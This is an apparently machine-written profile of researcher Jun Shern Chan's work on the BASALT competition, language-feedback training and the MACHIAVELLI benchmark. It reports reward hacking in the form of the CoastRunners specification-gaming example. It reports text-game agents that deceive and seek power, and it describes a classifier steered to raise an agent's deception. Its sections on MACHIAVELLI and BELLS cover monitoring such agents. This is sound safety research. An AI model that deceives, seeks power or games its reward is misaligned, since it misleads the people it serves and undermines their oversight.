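# Jun Shern Chan: from language-model research at NYU to AI evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic

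## Engineering background and first work on AI safety

Jun Shern Chan is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Chan started as an engineer on self-driving cars, then did research at New York University, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety. Chan later worked as a contractor for OpenAI's Preparedness team, which measures severe risks from the company's most capable models. By June 2025, Chan's website listed a newer position on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what advanced models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Much of Chan's later work consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems.

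Chan is the family name. It comes first on some papers and last on others, and the order can differ between copies of the same work. The preprint of *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists "Chan Jun Shern" as a co-author, while the proceedings copy has "Jun Shern Chan" and a library record has "Chan, Jun Shern". Anyone searching for Chan's papers needs to try both orders.

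### Imperial College London and Motional

Chan earned an undergraduate degree at Imperial College London and won the Student Centenary Prize for an undergraduate thesis. The electrical engineering department awards a prize of that name for an outstanding undergraduate project, according to the college's *Awards and Scholarships*, so Chan may well have studied in that department. Chan's website does not list the department, the subject of the thesis, the year of the degree or the dates of the engineering job.

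That job was at Motional, where Chan was a senior research engineer working on sensor calibration for autonomous vehicles. Hyundai Motor Group and the car-technology company Aptiv formed Motional. The company had its headquarters in Boston and an office in Singapore, according to its job advert *AV Robotics Intern JD* (2020).

A self-driving car carries several kinds of sensor, including cameras, which record colour and shape, and lidars, which send out laser pulses and measure distance from the reflections. Each sensor has its own position and angle on the car, so the same pedestrian has different coordinates in each one's data. Calibration means finding those positions and angles, along with internal properties such as lens distortion, precisely enough for the software to combine the data into one picture. If the software has a camera's direction wrong by one degree, it misplaces an object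 fifty metres away by almost ninety centimetres. Engineers traditionally park the car in a controlled scene with special markers, find the markers in each sensor's data, and adjust their estimates until the measurements agree. The research paper *UniCal* describes this method as costly and hard to extend to a whole fleet.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

Chan's first dated research is from 2021, when Chan and four teammates entered the MineRL BASALT competition. The competition's retrospective lists Chan's affiliation as "Independent". Rohin Shah, then at the University of California, Berkeley, led the organisers, and the results came out at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

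The competition was about agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code or making choices in a game. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning. A programmer writes a reward function, a rule that awards points for what happens, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of them. But the rule may be a poor description of what the programmer wanted, and researchers call it specification gaming when an agent exploits the difference. Shah and colleagues recall an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to go round in a loop, picking up power-ups for bonus points, and never finished the race.

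BASALT, short for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks", did away with the reward function. The organisers set four tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape of blocks and build with them:

- find a cave;
- build a scenic waterfall;
- pen up animals without disrupting a village;
- build a village house safely.

Each task came with a short description in English and deliberately awarded no points. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* (2021), the competition's official page, explains that real-world tasks do not come with a reward function, and that writing one can be hard even for a person who can easily say what they want. In the waterfall task, for example, a program can check whether water is flowing, but there is no obvious formula for "scenic".

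The BASALT proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), points out that all the tasks in an older sister competition, MineRL Diamond, had reward functions. Entrants in that competition used recordings of human players to reach a fixed reward with less practice in the game. BASALT's tasks had no reward functions, so agents had to learn from the recordings and anything else people could tell them.

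Researchers call people's demonstrations, preferences or written comments human feedback when they are used to train a model towards what people want. BASALT started with demonstrations, and the organisers supplied between 40 and 80 recordings of human players for each task. They also supplied a simple baseline agent that used behavioural cloning, which means it predicted a human player's next action from the image on the screen.

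The baseline's failures show the limits of copying human players. On the waterfall task, the agent did not seem to understand that it should make a waterfall. AIcrowd attributes this to the recordings, in which the players spent most of their time walking over hills and only a tiny part of it placing water, so an agent that copies the average moment mostly walks. The baseline also had no memory, so when it saw a waterfall, it could hardly tell whether it had just built it or had come across a natural one.

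Other kinds of feedback might fill such gaps. A person could watch two attempts and pick the better one, or point to a moment in a recording and tell the agent that this was the right place for a waterfall. The rules allowed up to ten hours of such live feedback and four days of computing across all four tasks. They also barred entrants from reading the game's internal data, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because such data isn't available in the real world.

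### How people judged the entries

Without a reward function, the organisers could not score agents automatically, so they used human judges. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting conditions and chose the one that had done better. Website visitors and entrants made the early comparisons. For the final order, the organisers hired contractors with no stake in the result and needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking stabilised.

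A system called TrueSkill turned these choices into ratings. It works roughly like a chess rating, in that an agent's rating rises more when it beats a stronger opponent. Each agent had a separate rating for each of the four tasks, and these still had to be combined into one.

The organisers took an agent's rating *x*, subtracted the average rating μ of all entries on that task, and divided by the spread σ of those ratings (their standard deviation), or by 1 if the spread was smaller than 1:

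normalised score = (*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1)

They then averaged the four results. Dividing by the spread keeps any single task from dominating the average. The floor of 1 is for tasks on which everyone performs about equally, where σ is close to zero and dividing by it would make trivial differences look large.

The scores Shah and colleagues report for the leading teams and the baseline show that the house task was such a case. Chan's team was NotYourRL.

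| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina (fourth place) | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

NotYourRL came third overall and had the best score on the animal pen. KAIROS won almost entirely because of its score on the waterfall.

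The order of the top three teams deserves little weight. A single TrueSkill rating had an uncertainty of about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, averaging reduces this to around 0.35, which is still about three times the 0.12 gap between first and third place. The organisers thought a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the three, but they considered these teams' lead over the rest of the field large.

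The scores also only compare the agents with each other, so an agent could come first while failing most of the time. Even on the cave task, which the organisers had meant to be easy, the best entries succeeded far less often than people do, and nobody made much progress on the house task. The field was small too, because only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, although about 300 people had registered.

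### What Chan's team built

NotYourRL consisted of Alexander Fries, Alexandra Souly, Daniel del Castillo, Tom Lieberum and Chan. They based their system on a method that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018 for Atari games. The method combines human demonstrations and preferences.

The agent chooses its actions using a Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much long-run reward will follow each available action. It picks the action with the highest estimate. The team first trained this network on the human recordings, so that it gave the human player's action a higher estimate than the alternatives.

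To improve beyond imitation, a Q-network needs a reward, and BASALT had none. The team therefore trained another network, a reward model, to supply one. A reward model learns from pairs of short video clips with a label for the better clip in each pair. It gives each clip a number, and training adjusts the numbers until the better clips tend to have the higher ones. In the standard version of the technique, from Christiano and colleagues (2017), the model's predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

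P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B))

where *r*A and *r*B are the rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training penalises the model whenever it puts a low probability on the label.

In each round, the team collected preferences over clips, trained the reward model on them, trained the Q-network on the resulting rewards, and let the new agent play to produce clips for the next round.

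The team designed its entry to combine "human demos and preference ratings", as Chan's website puts it, but ran short of time and never asked people to rate clips. For the agent that won the prize, the team instead labelled pairs of clips by fixed rules: a clip of a human player always ranked above a clip of the agent, the agent always ranked above a player pressing buttons at random, and a clip from late in an episode ranked above an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

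The reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks. But training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's play, so the team left the reward model out and submitted the Q-network trained on demonstrations alone.

The team attributed this to good and bad clips that were easy to tell apart but held too little information about the task. That is plausible, because a network could distinguish a human player from a random one by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about caves or animal pens. High accuracy on the labels was therefore a poor guide to whether the reward was useful, since an agent trained on such a reward would learn to look human rather than to complete the task. The team expected real human ratings to help but never tested this.

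Some of the agent's performance probably came from simpler engineering. The team shortened the list of actions the agent could choose from by replacing smooth camera movement with a few fixed steps and removing useless combinations, such as walking forwards and backwards at once.

The other prize-winning teams did not use live human feedback either. KAIROS trained a network on about 82,000 human-labelled images to recognise caves, water or animals, and wrote rules by hand for much of what the agent did next. The obsidian team used only the recordings and a new imitation algorithm. The competition therefore gives little evidence of how much live ratings or corrections would have added, which was one of the more interesting things it might have shown.

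NotYourRL won $2,000 for third place, and the organising committee also gave the team the $500 award for the most creative research. Chan was also one of five winners of a lottery for people who had helped to judge the videos, as AIcrowd (2021) announced. The programme for the NeurIPS session on 9 December 2021 listed Chan and Lieberum as presenters of the team's work. The organisers had promised the top three teams co-authorship of the competition report, so Chan became one of its sixteen authors.

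In 2021 the organisers had planned to remove large files from the leading entries before retraining them, to make sure that nobody relied on a pre-trained model. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the 2022 contest instead encouraged entrants to start from a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

By then, researchers were using the same method on language models. These are neural networks trained to predict text, and they can then answer questions, write code or act as agents. People compare two of a model's answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and researchers fine-tune the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Chan turned to language-model research at New York University, where part of the work dealt with feedback that people write in words.

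## Language-model research at New York University with Ethan Perez

At NYU, Chan did research at CILVR (Computational Intelligence, Learning, Vision, and Robotics), a group of faculty, research scientists, postdocs and students who work on machine learning and its applications. Chan's website gives no job title or dates for this period, but the four papers from it first appeared between April 2022 and March 2023.

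Ethan Perez is the last author on all four papers, a position that usually goes to the project's supervisor in machine learning. Perez did a PhD at NYU under Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela and then joined Anthropic, according to a profile on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. A later Manifund profile lists Perez as the leader of Anthropic's adversarial robustness team. Jérémy Scheurer co-wrote all four papers and led two. Angelica Chen, also at NYU, led another. Cho, an NYU professor, and Jon Ander Campos, who was also affiliated with the University of the Basque Country, worked on the three about written feedback.

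Chan was also affiliated with the Fund for Alignment Research, the non-profit now called FAR.AI. The April 2022 paper lists Chan only at NYU, while the three later ones list both organisations. Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi led the fund, which lent engineers to AI safety researchers and described this as "a technical team as a service". Its job advert *Operations Manager* (2022) explains that the fund could not yet hire people directly, so its staff worked as contractors.

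The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. It recommended $425,800 for the Fund so that Perez could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models, meaning behaviour that departs from what people want. Open Philanthropy dates its first support to October 2021 and later added $463,693. Chan may have been one of the four engineers, though the grant pages name only Perez. Both 2022 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and the second has four authors besides Perez, all with both affiliations.

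### Turning web tables into training tasks

Chan was first author of one of the four papers, *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (Chan, Pieler and colleagues, 2022). It studies few-shot learning, in which a model does a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. For example, a language model given five labelled film reviews and a sixth without a label may supply the missing label, although nobody trained it to sort reviews. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on many tasks in this format made models better at new ones, and that larger and more varied collections of tasks helped more. The paper took this approach to an extreme by making tasks automatically from tables on the web.

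Their recipe was to hide one column and have the model predict it from the others. Here is part of a table from Google's support site, slightly reworded:

| If you want to | Then |
|---|---|
| Report spam | Send in a spam report |
| Have a page or site taken down | File a request to remove the URL |
| Change how fast Google crawls a site | Request a change in crawl rate |

To make a task from these rows, a program leaves the first two complete and hides the "Then" entry in the third. The prompt then contains two solved examples and an unsolved one, with the column heading before each entry, and the right answer is "Request a change in crawl rate". Hiding the third row's entry in the other column instead produces a second task, where the model must infer what the person wanted from what they did. A table with three columns produces three tasks in the same way.

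The team started from a public collection of 50 million web tables. It rejected tables with fewer than six different rows and those in which a fifth or more of the text was numbers, names, symbols or the like. It also capped each website at 2,500 tasks, because one college-review site would otherwise have supplied 41 per cent of the total. The finished dataset, UnpredicTable, has 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites.

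The main experiments used GPT-2 large, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The team fine-tuned it with MetaICL, a method from Min and colleagues (2021). At each step the model receives *k* inputs *x* with their answers *y*, plus one more input, and training increases

log P(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*ₖ₊₁)

which is the log-probability of the right final answer given everything in the prompt.

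A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the table tasks beat the original GPT-2 in all five groups of tests. The last column below gives the scores after fine-tuning on language tasks that researchers compiled by hand, excluding tasks of the kind being tested.

| Type of test (average score, %) | GPT-2 with examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on web tables | Fine-tuned on curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
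| Tasks with little training data | 38.2 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| Classification | 37.4 | 46.1 | 38.2 |
| Question answering | 40.2 | 42.3 | 38.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 36.3 | 49.0 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 33.7 | 45.7 | 33.1 |

Fine-tuning on the tables improved GPT-2's performance, but the resulting model was still weak. It did better than random guessing on 23 of the 52 tests that the team used for closer analysis, the same number as before fine-tuning.

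### The odd result with narrow data

Going beyond 40 tasks brought no improvement, scores fell beyond 5,000 tasks, and taking only one task from each website made little difference. These results suggest that variety was not what helped.

The team then tried narrow training sets, each from one website, one cluster of similar tasks or one existing language dataset. Some worked better than the varied mixture of 5,000 table tasks. Tables from support.google.com raised the average score on the 52 tests by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the mixture and 6.7 for 40 curated datasets, even though none of the tests were about software. Tables from two video-game sites did about as well as the mixture, while Wikipedia and two sites of study questions gave disappointing results.

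People could not predict which tasks would be useful either. The team sorted 2,000 tasks by hand into high, middle and low quality, and counted a task as high quality if it tested something like logic or general knowledge. Models fine-tuned on the high-quality and low-quality groups scored less than one point apart.

Chan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model the general skill of using examples in a prompt, rather than knowledge of any subject. The best evidence is that very different training sets improved the same tests. Eight of the ten tests that improved most were the same for a set of software documentation as for a set of general facts. If the model had been learning content, the two sets should have improved different tests.

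That still doesn't explain why some websites were so much better than others for teaching the skill. The team looked for a pattern and found none, and it could not say why scores improved most on certain tests. A fifth of the tests accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the total improvement, and even with support.google.com the median gain was only 3.6 points.

The lead of support.google.com over the curated data also deserves some caution. The team compared about 90 training sets on the same 52 tests, and the top score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck, so a lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The broader finding is better supported, since several unlikely datasets came close to the curated ones. Chan and colleagues published the paper in July 2023 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

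### Learning from written comments

Like Chan's BASALT entry, the other three papers were about human feedback, but this time people gave it in writing. In a written comment, people can explain what is wrong with a summary and how to fix it, while choosing the better of two summaries shows only which one they prefer.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned comments into training data. They tested the method on summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit:

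1. A language model summarises a post and a person comments on the summary. The model then receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revisions.
2. A program selects the revision closest in meaning to the comment.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model to write the selected revision when it receives only the post.

Because of the last step, the finished model needs no comments when people use it. It has to write the better summary on its first attempt.

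For the selection, a separate neural network converted the comment and each revision into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. With *f* for the comment's vector and *r* for a revision's, the score was the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (*f* · *r*) / (|*f*| |*r*|)

This works if the comment describes the summary that the person wants, as "Mention that she had already apologised" does, because a good revision would resemble the comment. A comment like "Too long and rather vague" only describes the existing summary's faults, so a revision that resembled it would be bad.

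The method also needs a model that can act on a comment. The team tested this by asking models of different sizes to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7 per cent of the time, and the two smaller versions about 1 per cent.

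Fine-tuned using comments on just 100 summaries, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 51 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. Fine-tuning on the model's uncorrected first drafts gave 44 per cent. Chan's website describes the 51 per cent result as "human-level summarization quality with just 100 feedback samples". But the test covered only 100 posts, Reddit users had written the human summaries for their own posts, and the researchers had written the comments themselves.

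### From 100 comments to 5,000

The larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). The team hired annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries and to write their own. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000. The annotators' summaries were a much tougher standard than the Reddit users' summaries, because evaluators preferred them 72 per cent of the time.

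The old way of selecting revisions stopped working. Evaluators preferred its choices to random ones only 48 per cent of the time, probably because the annotators' comments varied more and less often described the ideal summary. The team instead asked a language model whether each revision had followed the comment, and scored the revision by the probability of "yes":

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

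Averaged over five wordings of the question, this beat random selection 56 per cent of the time.

These are the rates at which evaluators preferred each method's output to the annotators' summaries, using all 5,000 training examples where the method needed them:

| Method | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on first drafts | 27.3% |
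| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% |
| ILF | 31.3% |
| ILF plus a reward model | 50.8% |

For the last method, the team trained a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries. The ILF model then wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best one. This method produced the follow-up's human-level result, and it depends heavily on the comparisons that written feedback was supposed to improve on. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following GPT-3 also beat ILF alone, although it took far more computing per summary.

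ILF beat fine-tuning on human summaries by only 2.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of 1.7. The 2022 result did not recur. With 100 comments, ILF now did worse than the instruction-following model it was meant to improve. Scheurer and colleagues think the difference in comments may explain much of this. Comments still helped the model revise. Evaluators preferred revisions to first drafts 59 per cent of the time when the model revised without a comment, and 64 per cent when it had one. Selecting the best revision raised this to 69 per cent.

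### The same method on code

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to short Python programs. Revised programs are easier to check than revised summaries, because a computer can run them and test whether they give the right results.

In one task, the model had to write a program to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Its program sorted the list and added the first three, which is wrong if the list contains zero or negative numbers. After an annotator pointed this out, the revised program removed those numbers first.

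The team used CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and tasks it had failed in all 30 attempts. It first fine-tuned one copy on 44 human corrections so that it could act on comments. This copy then tried to repair programs for 128 other tasks and produced at least one working program for 78 of them. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono on those 78 repaired programs, without the comments.

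On 100 test tasks, the share of programs that worked rose from 26 to 36 per cent. Fine-tuning on the annotators' repairs gave 33 per cent, and fine-tuning on the benchmark's official solutions gave only 22. The official solutions may have been too unlike the model's usual code for it to learn much from so few examples. The 3-point lead over human repairs is weak evidence on such a small test.

The quality of the comments mattered more. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote both comments and repairs, the final score was at most 25 per cent in the main comparison, slightly below the untrained model's 26. Its comments sometimes praised broken code or only restated the task. Human comments were better, but each comment and repair cost about $23 and took about 27 minutes. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, and the repair model did worse when a comment addressed more bugs.

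In *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the researchers suggested that ILF might be safer than training on preferences alone, because written feedback could guide how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. The summarisation and coding experiments did not test this.

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) is a journal article that combines the two 2023 papers. By then Scheurer had moved to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

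### How training on written feedback has developed

ILF is now a method for newer ones to beat. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, treat it as a special case of a broader approach and identify a weakness: it learns only from revisions that succeed. In their notation, each revision *y*₁ changes the model in proportion to

*R* × ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *x*₀)

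where *R* is 1 for a good revision and 0 for a bad one, and the rest is the change that would make the model more likely to write *y*₁ from the original prompt *x*₀. A bad revision therefore has no effect.

Song and colleagues replace *R* with *R* − *b*, where *b* is the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of those succeed, a good revision counts for 0.75 and a bad one for −0.25, so the model also learns what to avoid. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 6 to 80 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning without comments reached 37 per cent. The gain on a set of competition mathematics problems was much smaller, at 55 against 53 per cent. ILF's approach did worse than the new method on both kinds of problem.

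Other researchers have dropped the revision. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes training a model directly on responses and the comments they received. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the model its own failed answer with an error message or other feedback, then compare how probable each word of the answer is with and without that feedback. Training makes words less likely where the feedback lowers their probability, so it can correct the faulty part of a program without changing the rest. The method scored 48.8 per cent on a set of competitive programming problems, against 41.2 for a strong method that learns only from pass or fail.

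More feedback does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar method on code for graphics chips, in which adding error messages and test results lowered the average score from 30.4 to 26.3 per cent. The three runs with feedback ranged from 19 to 36 per cent, so the experiment shows no benefit from feedback but is only weak evidence of harm. The model was large, at 120 billion parameters, so the error messages may have given it no new information.

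The biggest change since Chan's papers is that feedback no longer has to come from people. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists compiler errors and failed tests as sources of feedback alongside human criticism, and in Song and colleagues' experiments a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the comments. Using a model avoids the cost of annotators, but the model has to detect the mistake. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that self-correction gets worse when the critic misses the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is correcting.

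## Machine ethics research with Dan Hendrycks's group

While the last NYU papers were still coming out, Chan began working with Dan Hendrycks on machine ethics, the attempt to build AI systems that take moral considerations into account. Chan did this through an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Chan as a former intern who came to study power-seeking in AI agents with Hendrycks, and confirms that Chan's Imperial degree was in electrical and electronic engineering. The entry gives no dates, but it mentions NYU as an earlier position, and Chan's first paper with Hendrycks, from October 2022, gives UC Berkeley as Chan's affiliation.

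*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes CHAI's goal as "provably beneficial systems". Chan's work with Hendrycks was more experimental and produced datasets and a benchmark. These can show that an agent misbehaves but cannot prove that it never will.

Hendrycks was a PhD student at Berkeley until 2022, with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song as advisers. According to the World Economic Forum's biography of Hendrycks, he contributed to MMLU and MATH, two widely used benchmarks for language models. In 2022 Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. CAIS became widely known in May 2023 for a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the leaders of major AI companies signed. Chan's website gives no dates or job title for the research at CAIS.

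The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* includes two papers Chan co-authored, both under machine ethics. Mantas Mazeika, then at the University of Illinois, led the first with Eric Tang. Andy Zou of UC Berkeley worked on both and led the second with Alexander Pan and Chan. Scott Emmons, a leader of the Fund for Alignment Research, worked on the second and supervised interns at CHAI.

### Predicting how a video makes people feel

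Video recommendation systems often optimize for watch time, but a video can hold people's attention by making them angry or envious. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) tested whether a model could predict viewers' feelings from the pictures alone. Chan wrote the paper with Mazeika, Tang, Zou, Steven Basart, Song, David Forsyth, Steinhardt and Hendrycks.

The team built two datasets. Video Cognitive Empathy has 61,046 silent clips of about 14 seconds each. About 13 paid annotators watched each clip, picked from a list of 27 the emotions it evoked most strongly, and rated their intensity from 1 to 10. For Video to Valence, which reuses 26,670 of these clips, annotators chose the more pleasant of two clips, and the team kept a pair only if at least eight of nine agreed.

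On the first dataset, the best model's top guess was among the three strongest emotions for 68.9 per cent of clips. Random guessing would score 11.1 per cent, and always guessing amusement would score 35.7 per cent. On the second, models learned to give each clip a pleasantness score, using the same formula as the reward models described earlier. The best model identified the more pleasant clip 86.7 per cent of the time, but put lists of three or four clips in the right order only 44.6 per cent of the time.

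The 86.7 per cent is for easy cases, because the team had discarded the pairs on which people disagreed. Without earlier training to recognise human actions in videos, the model scored only 63.4 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues warned that their annotators did not represent a broad range of cultures, and discouraged using the annotations in real products.

### Text games with labels for harm

The second paper, *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Pan, Chan and colleagues asked whether agents trained to maximise reward learn to deceive people and seek power. Their co-authors were Zou, Nathaniel Li, Basart, Thomas Woodside, Jonathan Ng, Hanlin Zhang, Emmons and Hendrycks. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

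The benchmark consists of 134 text adventures by professional writers, with 572,322 scenes in total. An agent reads a scene, picks an action from a list and moves to the next scene, often for about a hundred steps. It earns points by reaching goals in the story, such as winning an election or finding a treasure.

Labelling every scene for many kinds of harm would have been a huge job for people. The team used language models instead and reports that the models labelled scenes better than human annotators did. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring in detail and reports that a set of expert labels also exists as a gold standard.

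The labels cover three things:

- **Ethical violations.** There are thirteen categories, including deception, killing, stealing, spying and manipulation. The score in each category is the number of scenes in which the player does it.
- **Disutility.** This is the number of scenes in which the player's actions make other characters worse off.
- **Power.** The labels record physical force, money, influence on people's well-being and social influence.

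For power, the benchmark adds up the four amounts over a whole playthrough and averages the totals over *k* playthroughs:

power = (1/*k*) × Σ (physical + money + well-being + social)

In an invented example, an agent plays a spy who must get past a guard to steal some plans. It can pose as an inspector, knock the guard out or go home. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that the same choice always leads to the same next scene, so the labels on that scene can be used to score the choice. Posing as an inspector and walking in adds one each to the agent's counts for deception and trespassing. Knocking the guard out adds one each for physical harm, trespassing and disutility, and raises the agent's physical power. Going home adds nothing to these counts, but the agent doesn't get the points for the plans.

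The harm scores compare the agent with one that chooses at random. If our spy deceives people in six scenes and the random agent averages four, the spy's deception score is 100 × 6/4 = 150. Game points are a percentage of the points available. Because the harm scores count scenes, an agent that keeps a story going for longer can score higher without behaving worse per decision.

### Reward against good behaviour

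Pan and colleagues found "some tension" between earning reward and behaving ethically. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey Hendrycks co-wrote with Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and others, describes the results more strongly. According to the survey, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restraints achieved the most goals and behaved worst, and language models such as GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off.

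Mujtaba and colleagues later repeated the comparison on ten of the thirty test games. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps. For the language-model agents, they replaced GPT-4 with LLaMA 2 7B, a much smaller model that they did not train on the games. They also tested three ways of making agents behave better.

The simplest was a prompt that told the language model to be altruistic, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be greedy for power.

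Pan and colleagues' own method for reinforcement learning agents was an "artificial conscience", a second model that predicts whether an action is harmful. Like the agent that Chan's team built for BASALT, these agents use a Q-network. During training, the conscience subtracts a penalty λ from the network's estimate *Q* for an action if the action's harm score is above a threshold:

*Q*′ = *Q* − λ if the action looks harmful, and *Q*′ = *Q* otherwise

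If knocking out the guard has a value of 5 and going home has a value of 4, a penalty of 2 lowers the first to 3, and the agent goes home.

The third method, from Mujtaba and colleagues, leaves the trained agent alone and changes its choices during play. A classifier, trained on the benchmark's labels, gives its own probability for each action, and the agent uses a weighted average:

*P*(action) = (1 − α) × *P*(agent) + α × *P*(classifier)

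With α = 0.5, if the agent gives an action a probability of 80 per cent and the classifier gives it 10 per cent, the combined probability is 45 per cent.

These are the results, with the random agent's harm scores set to 100:

| Agent | Game points (%) | Power | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 142 |
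| Trained for reward, with conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 98 |
| Trained for reward, classifier at α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 | 79 |
| Trained for reward, classifier at α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 | 65 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 104 | 107 |
| Language model, ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 97 | 108 |

The classifier rows combine results from several agents, each steered away from one kind of harm, and their deception scores come from the agents steered away from deception.

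The conscience gave the best trade-off between points and violations. It reduced the agent's points by about 7 per cent and removed most of the extra violations, which supports Pan and colleagues' conclusion that agents can be both competent and moral. The classifier at half strength reduced total violations slightly further but lost the agent almost half its points. However, the classifier works without retraining the agent and can target a particular harm, such as deception, more strongly.

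Mujtaba and colleagues also set the classifier to favour deception, with α = 0.8, and the deception score of the agent with a conscience rose from 98 to 162. Anyone who can adjust the agent's choices this way can therefore undo much of the effect of its ethical training.

The language model's results are weak evidence about its ethics. It scored barely more points than random choices, so it was hardly pursuing the goals, and an agent that plays almost at random will have harm scores near 100. The ethical prompt lowered total violations slightly but did not reduce deception, even though it included an instruction not to lie. A stronger model might follow the instruction better.

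Scores also varied widely between games. The reward-trained agent's deception score averaged 142 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 139. Most of the improvements from the classifier were statistically significant, but those for stealing, spying, trespassing and money were not.

### Doubts about the benchmark

Killing a character in a story harms nobody, and a language model that chooses the villain's option may only be continuing the story in a familiar style. The basic prompt also tells it to collect as many achievements and points as possible. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, used MACHIAVELLI's games to test tools for monitoring agents, and they accept that it is not meant to be a realistic setting for harm by AI. They chose it because the stories contain varied conflicts between acting well and succeeding, and because language models could already play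 through the games without web searches or other tools.

This is a good reason to use the games for developing methods, but a deception score doesn't measure how often the same model would deceive a customer. Mujtaba and colleagues likewise call for tests in areas where ethical failures have real consequences.

Some stories also offer few harmless options, and Dorn and colleagues give *Death Collector* as an example. In Mujtaba and colleagues' tests, even an agent that could see the true labels and tried to avoid deception had a deception score of 34. Avoiding one harm can also lead to another, since a game may offer a lie as the alternative to a killing. Comparing each agent with random play corrects for some of this, but Dorn and colleagues argue that a fair judgement has to consider what else the agent could have done.

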